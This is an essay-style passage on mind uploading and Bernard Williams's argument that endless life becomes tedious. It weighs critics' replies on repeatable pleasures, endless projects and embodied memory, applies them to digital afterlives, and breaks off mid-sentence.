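# Boredom and the badness of endless life in a digital afterlife

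## What an endless digital life would be

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology that would let a person go on living as a computer program. According to Wikipedia's *Mind uploading* (2025), a scan would capture the mental state of a particular brain, and a computer would then run that brain's information processing and respond in essentially the same way as the original. An *upload* is a mind that runs on a computer as a detailed copy of a particular person's brain. A *digital afterlife* is an upload's continued conscious life in a simulated world after the person's body has died.

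A digital life has no equivalent of old age. A program can run for as long as somebody maintains the machine, and the operator can move it to a new machine when the old one wears out. This raises again the old question of whether a person who lived forever would get bored. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become intolerable to anyone who kept the same character. He was thinking of a human being with a body, and some of his assumptions do not hold for an upload.

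### Uploads, and what they are not

Researchers call the technical side of the project whole brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system by any means that works, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if you ask it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory, or report that it had none.

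The phrase "digital immortality" causes some confusion because it covers two different things. Mou, Lan and Lu (2025), in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, distinguish online memorials and chatbots of the dead, which offer a kind of immortality for other people, from the transfer of consciousness, which would be immortality for oneself. Only the second can become bad for the person who has it, because a dead person represented by a chatbot is not there to be bored.

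This section assumes that uploads are conscious and that an upload is the person whose life it continues, not a stranger with that person's memories. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey. But anyone who rejects either assumption has a much simpler objection to the digital afterlife than boredom.

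Human uploading is a long way off. The largest brain map to date, announced in September in Januszewski and Jain (2026), *A connectomics milestone*, is of a male fruit fly. It covers the brain and nerve cord, which have a little over 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has tens of billions. A map like this shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong each connection is or how each cell behaves. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual one that walked, groomed itself and ate. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) describes how much modellers must assume to produce such a simulation. For example, an influential 2024 fly-brain model gives every neuron the same threshold and time constants, because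 nobody can measure them cell by cell. The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), denies that anyone has uploaded a fly.

The mapping also destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. A person uploaded this way would already have died in the ordinary bodily sense, so "afterlife" is a fairly literal description.

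### Three kinds of very long life

People who talk about living forever may have quite different lives in mind, and it matters a good deal which one they mean.

The most modest kind of endless life is one without ageing. Someone with such a life would never die of old age or disease, but a car crash could still kill them. Steven Austad, who studies ageing, calculated in 2010 that such a person would live for 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. Williams's example, Elina Makropulos, falls a little short of this. In Karel Čapek's play, she has reached the age of 342 on an elixir of life, but she needs another dose to carry on, which she refuses. She could also have died at any point by falling off a horse. An upload that ran on one computer with no spare copy would be in roughly the same position as Austad's ageless person, because a hardware failure could end its life.

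*Optional immortality* is a life that can go on without limit but that the person can end. To have it, an upload would need backups in enough places that no single accident would be fatal, and a reliable way to stop permanently. An *exit* is a permanent stop at the upload's own request.

*Inescapable existence* is a life that goes on without limit and that the person cannot end. Outside religion, this is hard to picture for a creature with a body, since it would have to survive even a direct hit from a bomb. It is much easier to picture for an upload, because the operator of the machine only has to keep backups and decline to switch the program off. The upload cannot choose to end its life by jumping off a cliff, because the cliff is part of the simulation and the software determines the effect of the fall.

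Nobody can guarantee that a machine will run forever, but that would be little comfort to an upload that could not leave a machine that was going to run for a billion years. Whether an upload has optional immortality or an inescapable existence depends on who can stop the program. In practice, this could depend on a permission that the operator grants one year and withdraws the next.

Research on public attitudes does not yet help much here. Mou and colleagues asked 462 young adults in China to imagine several kinds of death and immortality. Participants responded most negatively to bodily immortality and had more mixed responses to digital immortality. In the digital scenario, the body dies and consciousness stays online permanently. This description fits an afterlife with or without a way out, so the answers cannot show how people would feel about each.

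### Passing boredom and tedium

*Passing boredom*, such as boredom in a long meeting, lifts after rest or a change of activity. *Tedium* is lasting boredom with life as a whole, in which nothing left to do engages the person. The singer Elina Makropulos has tedium, and by the end singing and silence are all the same to her.

The serious worry about an endless life is tedium, meaning boredom that becomes permanent because every change of activity that might have lifted it has already failed or would fail if the person tried it. Passing boredom doesn't count against the life, even if it happens infinitely often, so long as it keeps lifting. A simulated world offers an enormous range of possible changes, such as a new city, a new body or a new set of physical laws, so an upload might take far longer to reach tedium, but it does not follow that they would never reach it.

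Tedium gives a person a reason to leave an immortal life, but if the life is inescapable, they cannot act on that reason. The possibility of tedium, even if rather unlikely, therefore matters more in an inescapable life than in one they could leave.

### What a computer changes

If a mind runs as software, whoever controls the computer can run it faster or slower, pause it, copy it, restore it from a backup or edit it, as people routinely do with other software. Whoever is in control may or may not be the uploaded mind itself. Nobody has done any of these things to a human mind, and what follows assumes that uploading works.

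**Running speed.** A faster computer could run the same mind through more experience in the same number of hours. *Subjective time* is time as the upload lives it:

$$\text{subjective time} = \text{calendar time} \times \text{running speed}$$

where a speed of 1 is that of a biological human brain. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year is 1,000 lived years. If the speed varies, the lived time for each stretch adds up, so a year at 1,000 followed by a year at 1 comes to 1,001 lived years. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows what speeds would be practical.

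Even so, at that speed Elina Makropulos's 342 years would pass in about 125 days. If accidents destroyed computers as often as they would kill Austad's ageless people, a fast upload with no backup could expect to live about 5.8 million subjective years. So if tedium sets in at some age, even a very old age, a fast upload might reach it while people who knew the person before uploading were still alive.

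Speed also cuts the upload off from anyone who runs more slowly. An hour's conversation with a living friend would take up about six weeks of the upload's time, most of it spent waiting for the next word. New episodes of a weekly television series would arrive every 19 lived years. Other uploads at the same speed would be normal company, but they too would have to make most of their own novelty. A mind at this speed might use up what its world has to offer faster than anyone could add to it.

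A paused upload has a running speed of zero, so calendar time passes but subjective time does not. Lifeboat Foundation's *Whole Brain Emulation & Substrate-Independence* says that uploads could be "paused without time passing". A pause would therefore differ from sleep or a holiday, because a mind that was weary when it stopped would be just as weary when it restarted a century later, with no sense of having been away.

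A pause could still help in another way, because the world would change in the meantime. An upload that ran at human speed for one year in every thousand would wake each time to a thousand years' worth of new music and science. An endless life might therefore stay interesting by waiting for other people to produce interesting things, provided that some people don't pause.

**Copying.** An operator could start a second copy of an upload from the same stored state. The two would share every memory up to that moment and then diverge. One might learn the piano while the other studies mathematics. Copying gives a person more lives without making any of them longer. If ten copies each live for a year, they live ten years in total, but no copy lives for more than one.

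Copying also casts some doubt on whether an upload is the person it continues, and so on who has the endless life. Two copies have equally good claims to continue the original, but they are plainly two people once one can play the piano and the other can't. If one copy then ends its life and the other does not, it is unclear whether the original person has left the afterlife.

**Restoring from backup.** A backup is a saved earlier state of an upload. When an operator restores it, the mind restarts from that state and remembers nothing it has lived through since. This is useful after an accident. It could also be a drastic treatment for boredom, since an upload that had grown sick of everything after 10,000 years could return to its state at 500 and find most of the world fresh again. This raises the question of whether the upload would be living an endless life or the same finite one over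 and over. Backups also create a difficulty for an upload that wants to die, because someone else could start it again from a stored copy.

**Editing.** An upload's stored state is data, so in principle someone could alter it directly. They might delete the memory of a novel so that the upload could read it again for the first time, strengthen a fading interest in chess, or reduce the upload's tendency to get bored. Editing would take far more knowledge than copying, which requires no understanding of a file's contents. To edit a mind safely, someone would have to know which features of the brain produce which features of the person, and researchers are still working that out for flies. Even if it could be done, the edited person might no longer care about the things that had made survival worth wanting.

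### Four positions

Williams argues that an endless life must become tedious, because a person who keeps the same character will eventually run out of reasons to go on. Many of his critics answer that worthwhile things do not run out, since there will always be another problem to work on or friend to make, and some pleasures are as good the thousandth time as the first. Others hold that if a mind tires of what the world has to offer, we could change the mind so that it doesn't. Some would accept the risk of tedium however these disputes turn out, provided the person can always leave.

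## Williams's case that endless life becomes intolerable

Williams first gave his argument in a 1972 lecture, part of a series on the immortality of the soul, and published it the next year as *The Makropulos case*. Other philosophers in the series had mostly asked whether human beings are immortal, but Williams said his subject was what a good thing it is that they are not. He still held that death is normally a misfortune, and he thought this follows from the same facts about human desire that would make living forever intolerable.

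### Elina Makropulos

Elina has lived so long because her father, court physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried the elixir on her. She has since used a series of names, all with the initials EM. By Williams's figures, she has been 42 for 300 of her 342 years. After her death, a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

Other accounts differ in the details. Pereira and Timmerman's *The (un)desirability of immortality* (2020) has Elina take the elixir at 37, and David Beglin's *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something* notes that she is 347 in the play itself. Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2017) works from Leoš Janáček's opera, which leaves out the play's debate and makes Elina more sympathetic, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. These differences don't affect the argument,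 but it does matter that Elina has lived for only a few centuries. Williams's complaint is about living too long, and for Williams immortality is bad because it guarantees that a person will.

Williams thinks that Elina is bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. He denies that this is peculiar to her, because he thinks that having a human character at all is almost enough to bring it about.

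### Why death is bad, and when it stops being bad

Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot be bad for anyone, because a dead person is not there to suffer from it. Williams replies that wanting something gives a person some reason to resist whatever would stop her from getting it, and death stops people from getting much of what they want. For example, a novelist who wants to finish her book has a reason to avoid dying before it is done.

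Some desires don't give a reason of this kind. Most people want to eat tomorrow, but someone who died tonight would have no hunger to satisfy. Williams calls this a *conditional desire* because a person has it only on the assumption of being alive. Gorman's example is wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes in one's nineties. A person might sincerely want this without caring whether she reaches ninety.

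A *categorical desire* gives a person a reason to stay alive. To show that people have such desires, Williams considers someone who thinks rationally about suicide and decides against it. Some desire must have led her to that decision. It can't have been conditional on her staying alive, because she was still deciding whether to stay alive.

Few people have a single project that gives them a reason to live. Williams describes a network of projects and says that life would lose its meaning only if a person lost all or most of them. The desires that give someone a reason to live can also be vague, but he doubts that the bare wish to stay alive would be enough. A person who seriously asks whether to go on living will need to want something that staying alive makes possible.

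Death can therefore also come too late. Someone who has no categorical desires left loses nothing she was living for when she dies.

### The argument in steps

Pereira and Timmerman reconstruct the essay as a chain of premises. In a shortened form it runs:

1. Every categorical desire is exhaustible, which means that, given enough time, the person will either satisfy it or lose interest in it.
2. So anyone who lives long enough will come to the end of all the categorical desires she has now.
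3. After that she will either be intolerably bored or have new and different categorical desires.
4. Neither prospect gives her a reason now to live beyond that point.
5. So she now has no reason to live beyond that point.

The first premise applies to desires such as wanting to see one's children grow up, since one day they will be grown. It also applies to a revolutionary's commitment, since the revolutionary will either see the revolution succeed or lose heart. A single project that could hold someone's interest forever would refute the premise, and many of Williams's critics think they have found one.

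If step 1 is true, so is step 2. A person has a limited number of categorical desires at any one time, so if each of them ends, there is a date by which they have all ended. But she may never be without any, because new ones may form before the old ones end. Williams therefore has to address the person who keeps acquiring new desires, and he does so with two conditions that an endless life must meet for anyone to have reason to want it.

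The *identity condition* is that the person who lives on must be me. The *character condition* is that the future life must fit the aims for which I now want to survive. (Gorman follows the philosopher John Martin Fischer in calling the second the "attractiveness condition".) A person who keeps her character and gets bored is still herself, but she has nothing to live for. If she instead stays interested by acquiring quite different desires, she may no longer want anything that her present self cares about. Some readers take Williams to mean that she would literally have become someone else. Pereira and Timmerman think it more plausible that he means this figuratively, and that the later person is still me but her life does not appeal to me as I am now. Whether that removes the reason to live on is much disputed, especially if the change is gradual.

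### Four alternatives that Williams rejects

Williams considers several kinds of immortality that might seem to avoid Elina's fate. A simulated world could provide a version of each of them.

Williams considers a series of separate lives, as in some beliefs about rebirth, where each life has its own character and no memory of the others, so boredom could not build up from one life to the next. He doubts that such a series would be the survival of one person. Even if it were, the later lives would have no connection with what the person now wants to survive for. An operator could produce the digital equivalent by wiping an upload's memory and character and starting afresh, but it would be hard to say why the new mind was the same person and not the next user of the same computer. Restoring an early backup would be better, because the restored mind has the aims of the person who saved it, and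 so Williams's objection to rebirth does not apply.

Teiresias, a seer in Greek myth, lived both as a man and as a woman. Williams uses him as the model for an immortal who passes through many very different lives and remembers them all. Memory would join the lives, and variety would hold off boredom. But suppose that Teiresias is a monk in one life and a gambler in the next. No single character runs through the lives or emerges from their sum. Williams concludes that Teiresias would be less a person than a phenomenon. Someone deciding whether to become him cannot tell whether his life would satisfy her aims, because most of it will belong to characters she doesn't share.

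An upload in a simulated world would fit the *Teiresias model* only if it edited its tastes and temperament as well as its circumstances, and then Williams's objection to the model would apply. The upload could spend one century as a fisherman and the next as a courtier, with a new body each time, and keep its memories throughout. But if only its circumstances changed, it would be in much the same position as Elina, who also changed her name and the people around her.

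Williams also considers a heaven quite unlike this world. He sees a "profound difficulty" in describing any unending state or activity that would not rightly bore someone whose character, with its own tastes and impatiences, had formed during a finite life. This applies directly to an upload, which begins as a copy of someone who has lived such a life. Even if the simulated heaven had four dimensions of space, the upload would arrive with that person's tastes and temperament. The difficulty would not apply, at least in this form, to a mind created inside the simulation with no earlier life.

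The last option is endless intellectual inquiry, which philosophers have often thought the best use of eternity. If the thinker becomes so absorbed in a problem that he loses himself, Williams asks what is left of the person who wanted to survive. If he does not lose himself, he can tire of thinking as he can of anything else. Williams also doubts that inquiry would stay as fulfilling as it is now for someone who could do nothing else. An upload could live this way, since it could do mathematics without any world outside the machine. But it would also have other things to do, so this last doubt has less force for a simulation than for a heaven of pure thought.

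### Boredom as a kind of perception

Williams describes boredom as a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to how poor a person's relation to her surroundings has become. She feels bored for roughly the reason that she sees an empty room as empty. On his view, a heaven or a well-run simulation that left out the unpleasant feeling of boredom would not thereby improve that relation.

Gorman explains the difference between passing boredom and tedium by noting that perceptions can be mistaken. Someone who has watched four episodes of a television show in a row may feel that she has had enough, then enjoy a fifth the next day. An afternoon when nothing seems worth doing usually ends the same way. In both cases it seemed to her that there was nothing to engage her, and she was wrong. In tedium, which Gorman calls "insurmountable overall boredom", the person is right that there is nothing to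 engage her.

Gorman also explains how she could be right about this in a world full of interesting things. To take an interest in something is to use certain capacities on it, such as attention, memory or assessment. The features of a thing that a particular person can engage with in this way are its "care-qualities" for her, and she can use them up. A mathematician who cannot look at another equation after seven hours has a sort of tunnel vision that will clear with rest, and mathematics still has care-qualities for her. But someone who has watched her favourite film hundreds of times may have used up its care-qualities, even if she thinks as highly of it as ever.

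This helps with a question about repetition raised by Sophie-Grace Chappell, another critic of Williams. If I climb the same mountain by a different route, or hear the same opera with a different cast, have I repeated myself? Chappell thinks yes and no are equally good answers. On Gorman's account, it depends on the person, and an experience is a repetition for her if it offers only care-qualities she has already used up. The designers of a simulated world might generate a million new cities. But if an upload cares about cities only for their architecture and cafés, and has exhausted its capacity to enjoy both, the next city is a repetition for it even though nobody has been there before. The number of different things in a simulation is therefore a poor guide to how long any one mind could stay interested.

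Beglin makes a related point in an earlier paper, *Should I Choose to Never Die?* (2017). Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin had complained that Williams's supporters think of projects as books in a large but finite library, which an immortal would eventually finish. Beglin answers that even if the library were endless, the reader might be unable to engage with any of the books. Listing the worthwhile things in the world therefore doesn't answer Williams, because he can agree that they exist and are worthwhile. But his defenders then need to explain why a person would lose the ability to engage with them.

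### Why the ability to engage might fail

Gorman responds to the charge that Williams holds immortal lives to an unfair standard. Fischer points out that mortal lives contain plenty of boredom and are still good, and he asks why Williams should demand something that makes boredom "unthinkable" in an immortal one. Aaron Smuts takes Williams to require that an immortal keep exactly the categorical desires she has now, which nobody requires of mortals. Gorman replies that the same standard applies to both, since any life is worth living only while the person has categorical desires to pursue. An immortal life is harder to keep worth living because it lasts long enough for the person to run out of these desires, a crisis that people with ordinary lifespans usually die too soon to face.

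To make the crisis inevitable, Gorman adds a premise on Williams's behalf: each person has only a finite number of categorical desires that are genuinely accessible to her, however many there are in the world. If that number is $N$ and none of them lasts longer than $T$ years, then a person who pursues them one after another will run out within

$$N \times T \text{ years.}$$

If a person had 2,000 projects that each took up to 50 years, to use invented figures, finishing them all would take at most 100,000 subjective years. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would finish them within a calendar century.

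Gorman defends the premise by distinguishing being free to do something from being able to take an interest in it. This answers the objection that most people could take up Japanese or oil painting tomorrow. A person's interests grow out of her earlier ones, and after thousands of years she may reach a point where nothing available appeals to her. She also cannot adopt an interest just because she needs one. An air passenger has an "interest" in finding her seat only because she wants to get to London. Similarly, someone who took up pottery purely to avoid tedium would have no motive for making pots beyond the wish not to be bored. On this reading, the character condition reflects how a person's present character limits what she can come to want, and is not an extra demand that Williams makes of immortals.

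This is a better argument than the one Smuts attacks, but it depends heavily on the claim that the number of accessible desires is finite. Gorman presents this as Williams's view of human psychology, and nobody has shown that it is true. A person's interests might equally well keep leading to new ones. The only case history is a fictional singer's, and *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) argues that neither Williams nor Chappell has firm grounds for their claims. Gorman does not accept Williams's full conclusion either, and thinks that people with certain unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, though nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

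Beglin looks for the explanation in what people's commitments mean to them. He starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people have to set priorities and decide what is worth caring about because their time is limited. When someone devotes her life to medicine, this is significant partly because she has given up the other lives she could have led. Beglin says that her life can then stand for something. Someone with time for everything gives up nothing for good, and Beglin suspects that each of her commitments would come to mean less. Eventually she might be unable to commit to anything as she once did, and feel alienated from her own life. This is what he takes Williams to mean by boredom.

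Beglin illustrates this with the film *Her*, in which a lonely man, Theodore, falls in love with Samantha, an artificially intelligent operating system, and is heartbroken to learn that she is also in love with 641 other people. She has time for all of them, but Theodore doesn't have the same place in her life that she has in his. Beglin thinks that an immortal who had 641 great loves in succession would face a similar problem when she looked back on her whole life. A fast upload could do what Samantha does, and talk to hundreds of other people during the long waits for a living friend's replies.

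A 50-year marriage fills more than half of an 80-year life but one per cent of a 5,000-year life, and its share approaches zero if the life never ends. It is unclear whether people care about this share. Beglin himself raises the possibility that someone could commit to something because it is important to her now, without needing it to be important to her life as a whole, and that this might be enough to keep her from boredom. Some scarcity would also remain, since an upload that missed a mortal friend's wedding could not go to it later.

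Beglin argues that people should hesitate to give up their mortality, that is, to become unable to die at all. He does not claim that boredom is inevitable. But someone who gives up her mortality risks endless misery, so he thinks boredom should first be unthinkable for her. It should be as remote a possibility as committing murder is for most people, though it need not be logically impossible. This demand is reasonable for an inescapable existence, but it seems excessive for an upload with a reliable exit, which could try endless life and leave if it got bored.

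Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, also defends Williams without claiming that everyone must run out of things to live for. On his reading, the argument needs to claim only that we could conceivably run out, and that if we did, we would die too late. The second claim describes a harm that he thinks critics have largely ignored. Someone who dies at 900 after two centuries of indifference has had to live through years she had no use for. An upload that can end its life once it has clearly become tedious dies only a little too late, while one that cannot must go on living through the tedium without end.

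Hauskeller's premise is easy to accept, but it also applies to ordinary lives. A woman of 40 could conceivably have nothing to live for at 60, but hardly anyone would say that this gives her a reason to die at 59. The possibility counts specially against an endless life only if the risk grows as the life goes on or the harm, when it comes, is far greater than in an ordinary life.

### Meaning without interest, and pleasure without projects

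Williams treats a life of complete boredom as meaningless. Pereira and Timmerman report an objection from Thaddeus Metz, who argues that a bored life can still have meaning. Even if Mother Teresa had been bored by every moment of her work with the sick, her life would have been significant because she helped so many people. If somebody sits through dull meetings so that her colleagues don't have to, her self-sacrifice may also give her life some meaning, and with it a reason to go on.

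A defender of Williams can answer that neither of these people has the boredom he meant. The bored Mother Teresa presumably still wanted the sick to have care and would have chosen to stay alive to provide it, so her desire was categorical. If we change the example so that she helps only out of habit and would not mind stopping, her life might still be valuable to others, but it is doubtful whether that gives *her* a reason to go on living. Williams held elsewhere that a person's reasons must connect with something she already cares about, and Metz's objection will look stronger to people who reject this view.

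On Metz's view, an upload that enjoyed nothing could still have a meaningful life by doing useful work for other people. A bored upload would find this kind of meaning much harder to get in a paradise where nobody needs anything. Even a meaningful life might be miserable to live, so Metz's objection doesn't show that tedium would be tolerable.

Other critics question the distinction between categorical and conditional desires. Beglin calls Williams's discussion of it "a bit vexed" and refers readers to Ben Bradley and Kris McDaniel, who examined its difficulties in 2013. Gorman accepts that the two classes may overlap. Ordinary pleasures, such as a woman's daily swim, show the problem. She wants to swim tomorrow only if she is alive tomorrow, so the desire seems conditional, and death would cancel it rather than frustrate it. Yet if she has twenty years of enjoyable swimming ahead of her,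 it is odd to say that she loses nothing by dying tonight unless she also has a categorical desire, such as to finish a novel. Many philosophers hold instead that death is bad because it deprives people of good things they would have had. If they are right, an upload with no categorical desires left might still have good reason to go on, as long as its days were pleasant.

One reply is to widen the class of categorical desires. Gorman includes anything that could complete the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can…", so the swim qualifies if the woman would stay alive for it. Beglin interprets Williams more narrowly, as meaning commitments so deep that a person's sense of who she is depends on them, and a swim would not normally be one. Each reading makes one of Williams's premises more plausible and another less plausible. If swims count, it is harder to believe that all categorical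 desires run out, since a person can apparently enjoy swimming any number of times. If only deep commitments count, they may well run out, but it is less obvious that someone who has lost them has nothing left to live for.

### Memories of an embodied life

Most of this debate carries over to uploads without much change. Ulatowski (2026), in *Do digital immortals dream of offline afterlives?*, argues that they face a further problem, which makes it impossible for a person to live an indefinitely long life in digital form. His argument goes roughly like this:

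1. If a digital immortal is an exact replica of a mortal, its mind is entirely directed towards an offline life, from weddings and the birth of children down to what the person had for breakfast on 22 June 1987.
2. To carry on that person's life, it must be able to conceive of these things and understand them.
3. To do that, it must know what it is like to be an embodied mortal.
4. It cannot know this.

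*The Datafication of the Soul* reports his conclusion as the claim that uploaded consciousness is metaphysically impossible and not merely beyond our technology.

The fourth step reverses Ulatowski's argument in *What Is It Like To Be Immortal?* (2019) that mortals cannot conceive of immortal life. He relied there on Thomas Nagel's claim that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, because bats perceive the world by echolocation. He also drew on Laurie Paul's idea of a transformative experience, whose character a person cannot know until she has had it. Paul's example is having a child, and Ulatowski thinks becoming immortal would be a much more extreme case. In his later paper, he claims that a digital immortal would be just as perplexed by embodied life.

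The reversal does not work well. People who wonder about bats have never been bats, but an upload that is the same person as the original spent its whole previous life as an embodied mortal. Paul's point concerns what someone can know before having an experience, and the upload has already had it. A woman who goes blind at 50 can still remember what red looks like. The fourth step is also hard to reconcile with the first. If the person could remember how the toast tasted on 22 June 1987, an exact replica can remember it too.

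Ulatowski might reply that the replica only seems to remember the toast, since it has never had a mouth. But that assumes the upload is somebody else, which is close to what he set out to prove. His other reason for the fourth step is that the upload would have to conceive of its own offline afterlife, which he thinks is far beyond its abilities. It isn't clear why it would have to, since people can remember a wedding without imagining a future one. A simulated body with working taste buds could also keep many of these memories fresh.

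A more limited worry about the character condition survives. When an upload first wakes, all its categorical desires come from an embodied life. Some of them, such as the desire to finish a book, would transfer easily. But a woman who wanted to survive to keep her father's farm going might still understand that aim and have no way to pursue it from inside a simulation. A simulated farm would not be the one she cared about. She might find on her first day, before boredom could set in, that much of what she had wanted to live for was out of reach.

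## The reply that worthwhile things do not run out

Many of Williams's critics reject his premise that every categorical desire comes to an end. They think plenty of desires could give a person reason to go on living forever, and that most of these are ordinary.

### Pleasures that bear repeating

Much of this reply relies on a distinction between self-exhausting and repeatable pleasures, which the philosopher John Martin Fischer drew in his 1994 essay *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*. A person wants a *self-exhausting* pleasure only once or a few times. Pereira and Timmerman suggest climbing Everest or solving a mathematical proof, which is rarely as satisfying to solve again. A person can expect to want a *repeatable* pleasure many times, such as a favourite song or the fireworks on New Year's Eve.

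Someone who plays her favourite song on a loop will soon be sick of it, but if she rotates it with others, the next hearing may be as good as the last. Against Professional Philosophy (2020), a philosophy website, summarises Fischer's condition as "appropriate distribution or patterning over time". Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, quote an earlier philosopher, Corliss Lamont, who said he still loved water after drinking it for 62 years.

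If Fischer is right, a limited stock of pleasures could fill unlimited time. Suppose that each pleasure lasts an hour and stays fresh if a person waits 30 days before repeating it. She would then need only 16 × 30 = 480 pleasures to fill 16 waking hours a day forever. Even if all her projects must end one day, these pleasures need not, because there is no date by which she must finish enjoying a song.

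An upload would have to space its pleasures in subjective time. If it heard the song, was paused for a year and then heard it again, it would experience the song twice in a row. Many repeatable pleasures also depend on appetites that the body renews. Lamont enjoyed water partly because he kept getting thirsty. An upload gets thirsty only if its emulation includes thirst, and designers who removed hunger and thirst as nuisances might also remove the pleasures of eating and drinking.

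Fischer thinks there is more to a good life than pleasure. He imagines someone who lives in comfort forever, with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, but with no love, friendship or achievement. This life lacks much of what people care about, and Fischer claims only that the person would still have a reason to prefer living to dying.

Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, doubts that such pleasures could give anyone a reason to live for billions of years. On this view, boredom depends on whether a person can see anything interesting and worthwhile to do, so someone with plenty of pleasures can still be bored. Even in an ordinary life, a bout of boredom can spoil a good meal, and permanent boredom might spoil all of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes that good meals will cure tedium, but it doesn't explain how tedium would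 start in someone who still enjoyed most of her day.

### Projects without an end

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also point to desires for something other than one's own experiences. A doctor who wants to cure diseases will probably never finish, because new viruses keep appearing. A reader might set out to read every interesting novel, but by the time she finished her list, authors would have written enough for another.

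Pereira and Timmerman collect several similar proposals. Neil Levy suggests pursuing truth and justice. J. J. Wisnewski imagines a musician who wants to be the best in the world, masters every existing instrument and then begins to invent new ones. Adam Buben, drawing on Kierkegaard, suggests self-development, because a person always has another fault to correct and may slip back into old ones. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, argues more generally that nobody does anything perfectly, and that this is why Monet kept painting water lilies. Tsuruta therefore rejects the idea that Elina is bored because she sings perfectly.

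Some of these projects would fare better than others in a simulated world. The reader depends on other people to write novels, so her running speed matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 novels are worth reading, that authors add 1,000 each calendar year, and that a keen reader gets through 100 a year. At human speed she falls further behind every year and never runs out. An upload at 1,000 times human speed reads 100,000 novels in a calendar year. It would catch up in a little over a calendar year, and then get only one new novel per lived year. The supply would never end, but it would be too small to keep the upload occupied. Other fast uploads could solve this by writing novels too.

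The doctor would have a different problem, because a simulated body has no diseases unless the designers include them. She could work on the diseases of people outside, if she had a way to send them her results. An invented disease might be just as hard to cure, but curing it would only remove an illness the designers had chosen to add. Justice and self-development seem more likely to last as pursuits, since uploads would presumably still quarrel and have faults.

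Truth is a harder case. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin concede that scientists might one day find a complete set of fundamental laws, and that an immortal could then learn them all. They answer that people would still want to apply the laws to medical, economic and environmental problems. This is a good answer for an immortal doctor or engineer on Earth, but a weaker one for an upload in a paradise whose designers have already solved those problems.

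Gorman objects to Wisnewski that not every new instrument is an interestingly different challenge, and that nobody knows whether infinitely many would be. The musician might eventually want to master the next instrument only because it would keep her busy, long after she had lost interest in what made the first ones worth learning.

Gorman prefers the example of a painter who wants to paint her best picture yet. If she succeeds, she can try to beat that one, so the goal runs out only if she paints a picture she knows she could never beat. Her subjects and techniques could also change a great deal, so the goal might stay interesting too. But endless improvements can add up to very little. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, all the improvements after the first add up to no more than the first. After ten more paintings, the improvement is about a thousandth of its original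 size. She still has a goal, but she may no longer be able to tell whether she has reached it.

A person might also care about a project and never get round to it. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this "motivation-boredom" and attribute the worry to the philosopher Todd May, who points out that an immortal would always have time to do things later. They reply that an immortal who doesn't age could still die in an accident, so she can't safely put things off. They set aside a life that nothing could end, because they find the idea hard to make sense of outside religion.

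An upload with many backups comes very close to such a life, and their reply doesn't cover it. But some deadlines would remain. If the orchestra plays on Friday, an immortal cellist has to practise before Friday, and a sick friend outside the simulation could die if an upload puts off working on a cure.

### Kagan's billionth painting

The philosopher Shelly Kagan grants that worthwhile things may never run out. He imagines an immortal who has toured all the great museums of the galaxy and seen billions of wonderful works of art. She can always find a painting she hasn't seen, but the unseen ones are "not new in a way that can still engage you afresh". Kagan expects the same of mathematics, where a mathematician might find a problem she hadn't solved and not care.

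Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that Kagan makes looking at a painting sound like extracting information from it. They argue that people also value the experience itself, and may see something new in a familiar painting after living a bit longer. They think Kagan's description would sound absurd if he applied it to friendship. Few people would say that they had had many friends, had got all they could from them, and now wanted something new.

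Pereira and Timmerman discuss a more exact version of Kagan's idea, according to which every desire can be satisfied only so many times before satisfying it again adds nothing to the person's life. They object that nothing seems to determine this number or how quickly the added value declines, so the principle looks invented to save Williams's view. They also doubt that it applies to love and friendship.

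Another problem is that a value can keep falling without reaching zero. If the first novel is worth ten units to a reader and each later one is worth slightly less, but never less than three, every novel is worth reading.

But a decline too slow for anyone to notice in 80 years could destroy a pleasure in an endless life. Suppose that Lamont's enjoyment of water had fallen by one part in a million every day. After 62 years he would still have had 98 per cent of it, and he would have said sincerely that he loved water as much as ever. After 10,000 years he would have had less than 3 per cent. So examples from ordinary lives, such as long happy marriages, can't show that a pleasure can be repeated forever.

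Gorman better explains why an immortal might stop caring, by distinguishing being free to do something from being able to take an interest in it. Gorman finds the finite library, a metaphor Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin object to, fairly apt provided that each person has her own library. The world may go on producing new pursuits, including some nobody can foresee, just as nobody in 1950 could have planned to become a skilled computer hacker. But someone who badly wants to share her grandmother's love of opera may go again and again and never come to love it. Gorman isn't sure that the pursuits that would interest *her* are finite, but thinks there is a real risk that they are.

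One reply, which Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote from Connie Rosati, is that some people find nearly everything interesting, and others are content with what looks to most people like very little. If that is right, tedium is a danger only for people with certain characters, whereas Williams thought it was inevitable for anyone with a human character.

Another possibility is that the library grows as the person reads. An interest in cooking might lead to one in chemistry, and chemistry to the history of dyes. Whether she ever runs out then depends on how many new interests each old one leads to before it ends. Call the average $m$. If $m$ is below 1 and she starts with $k$ interests, she can expect to have

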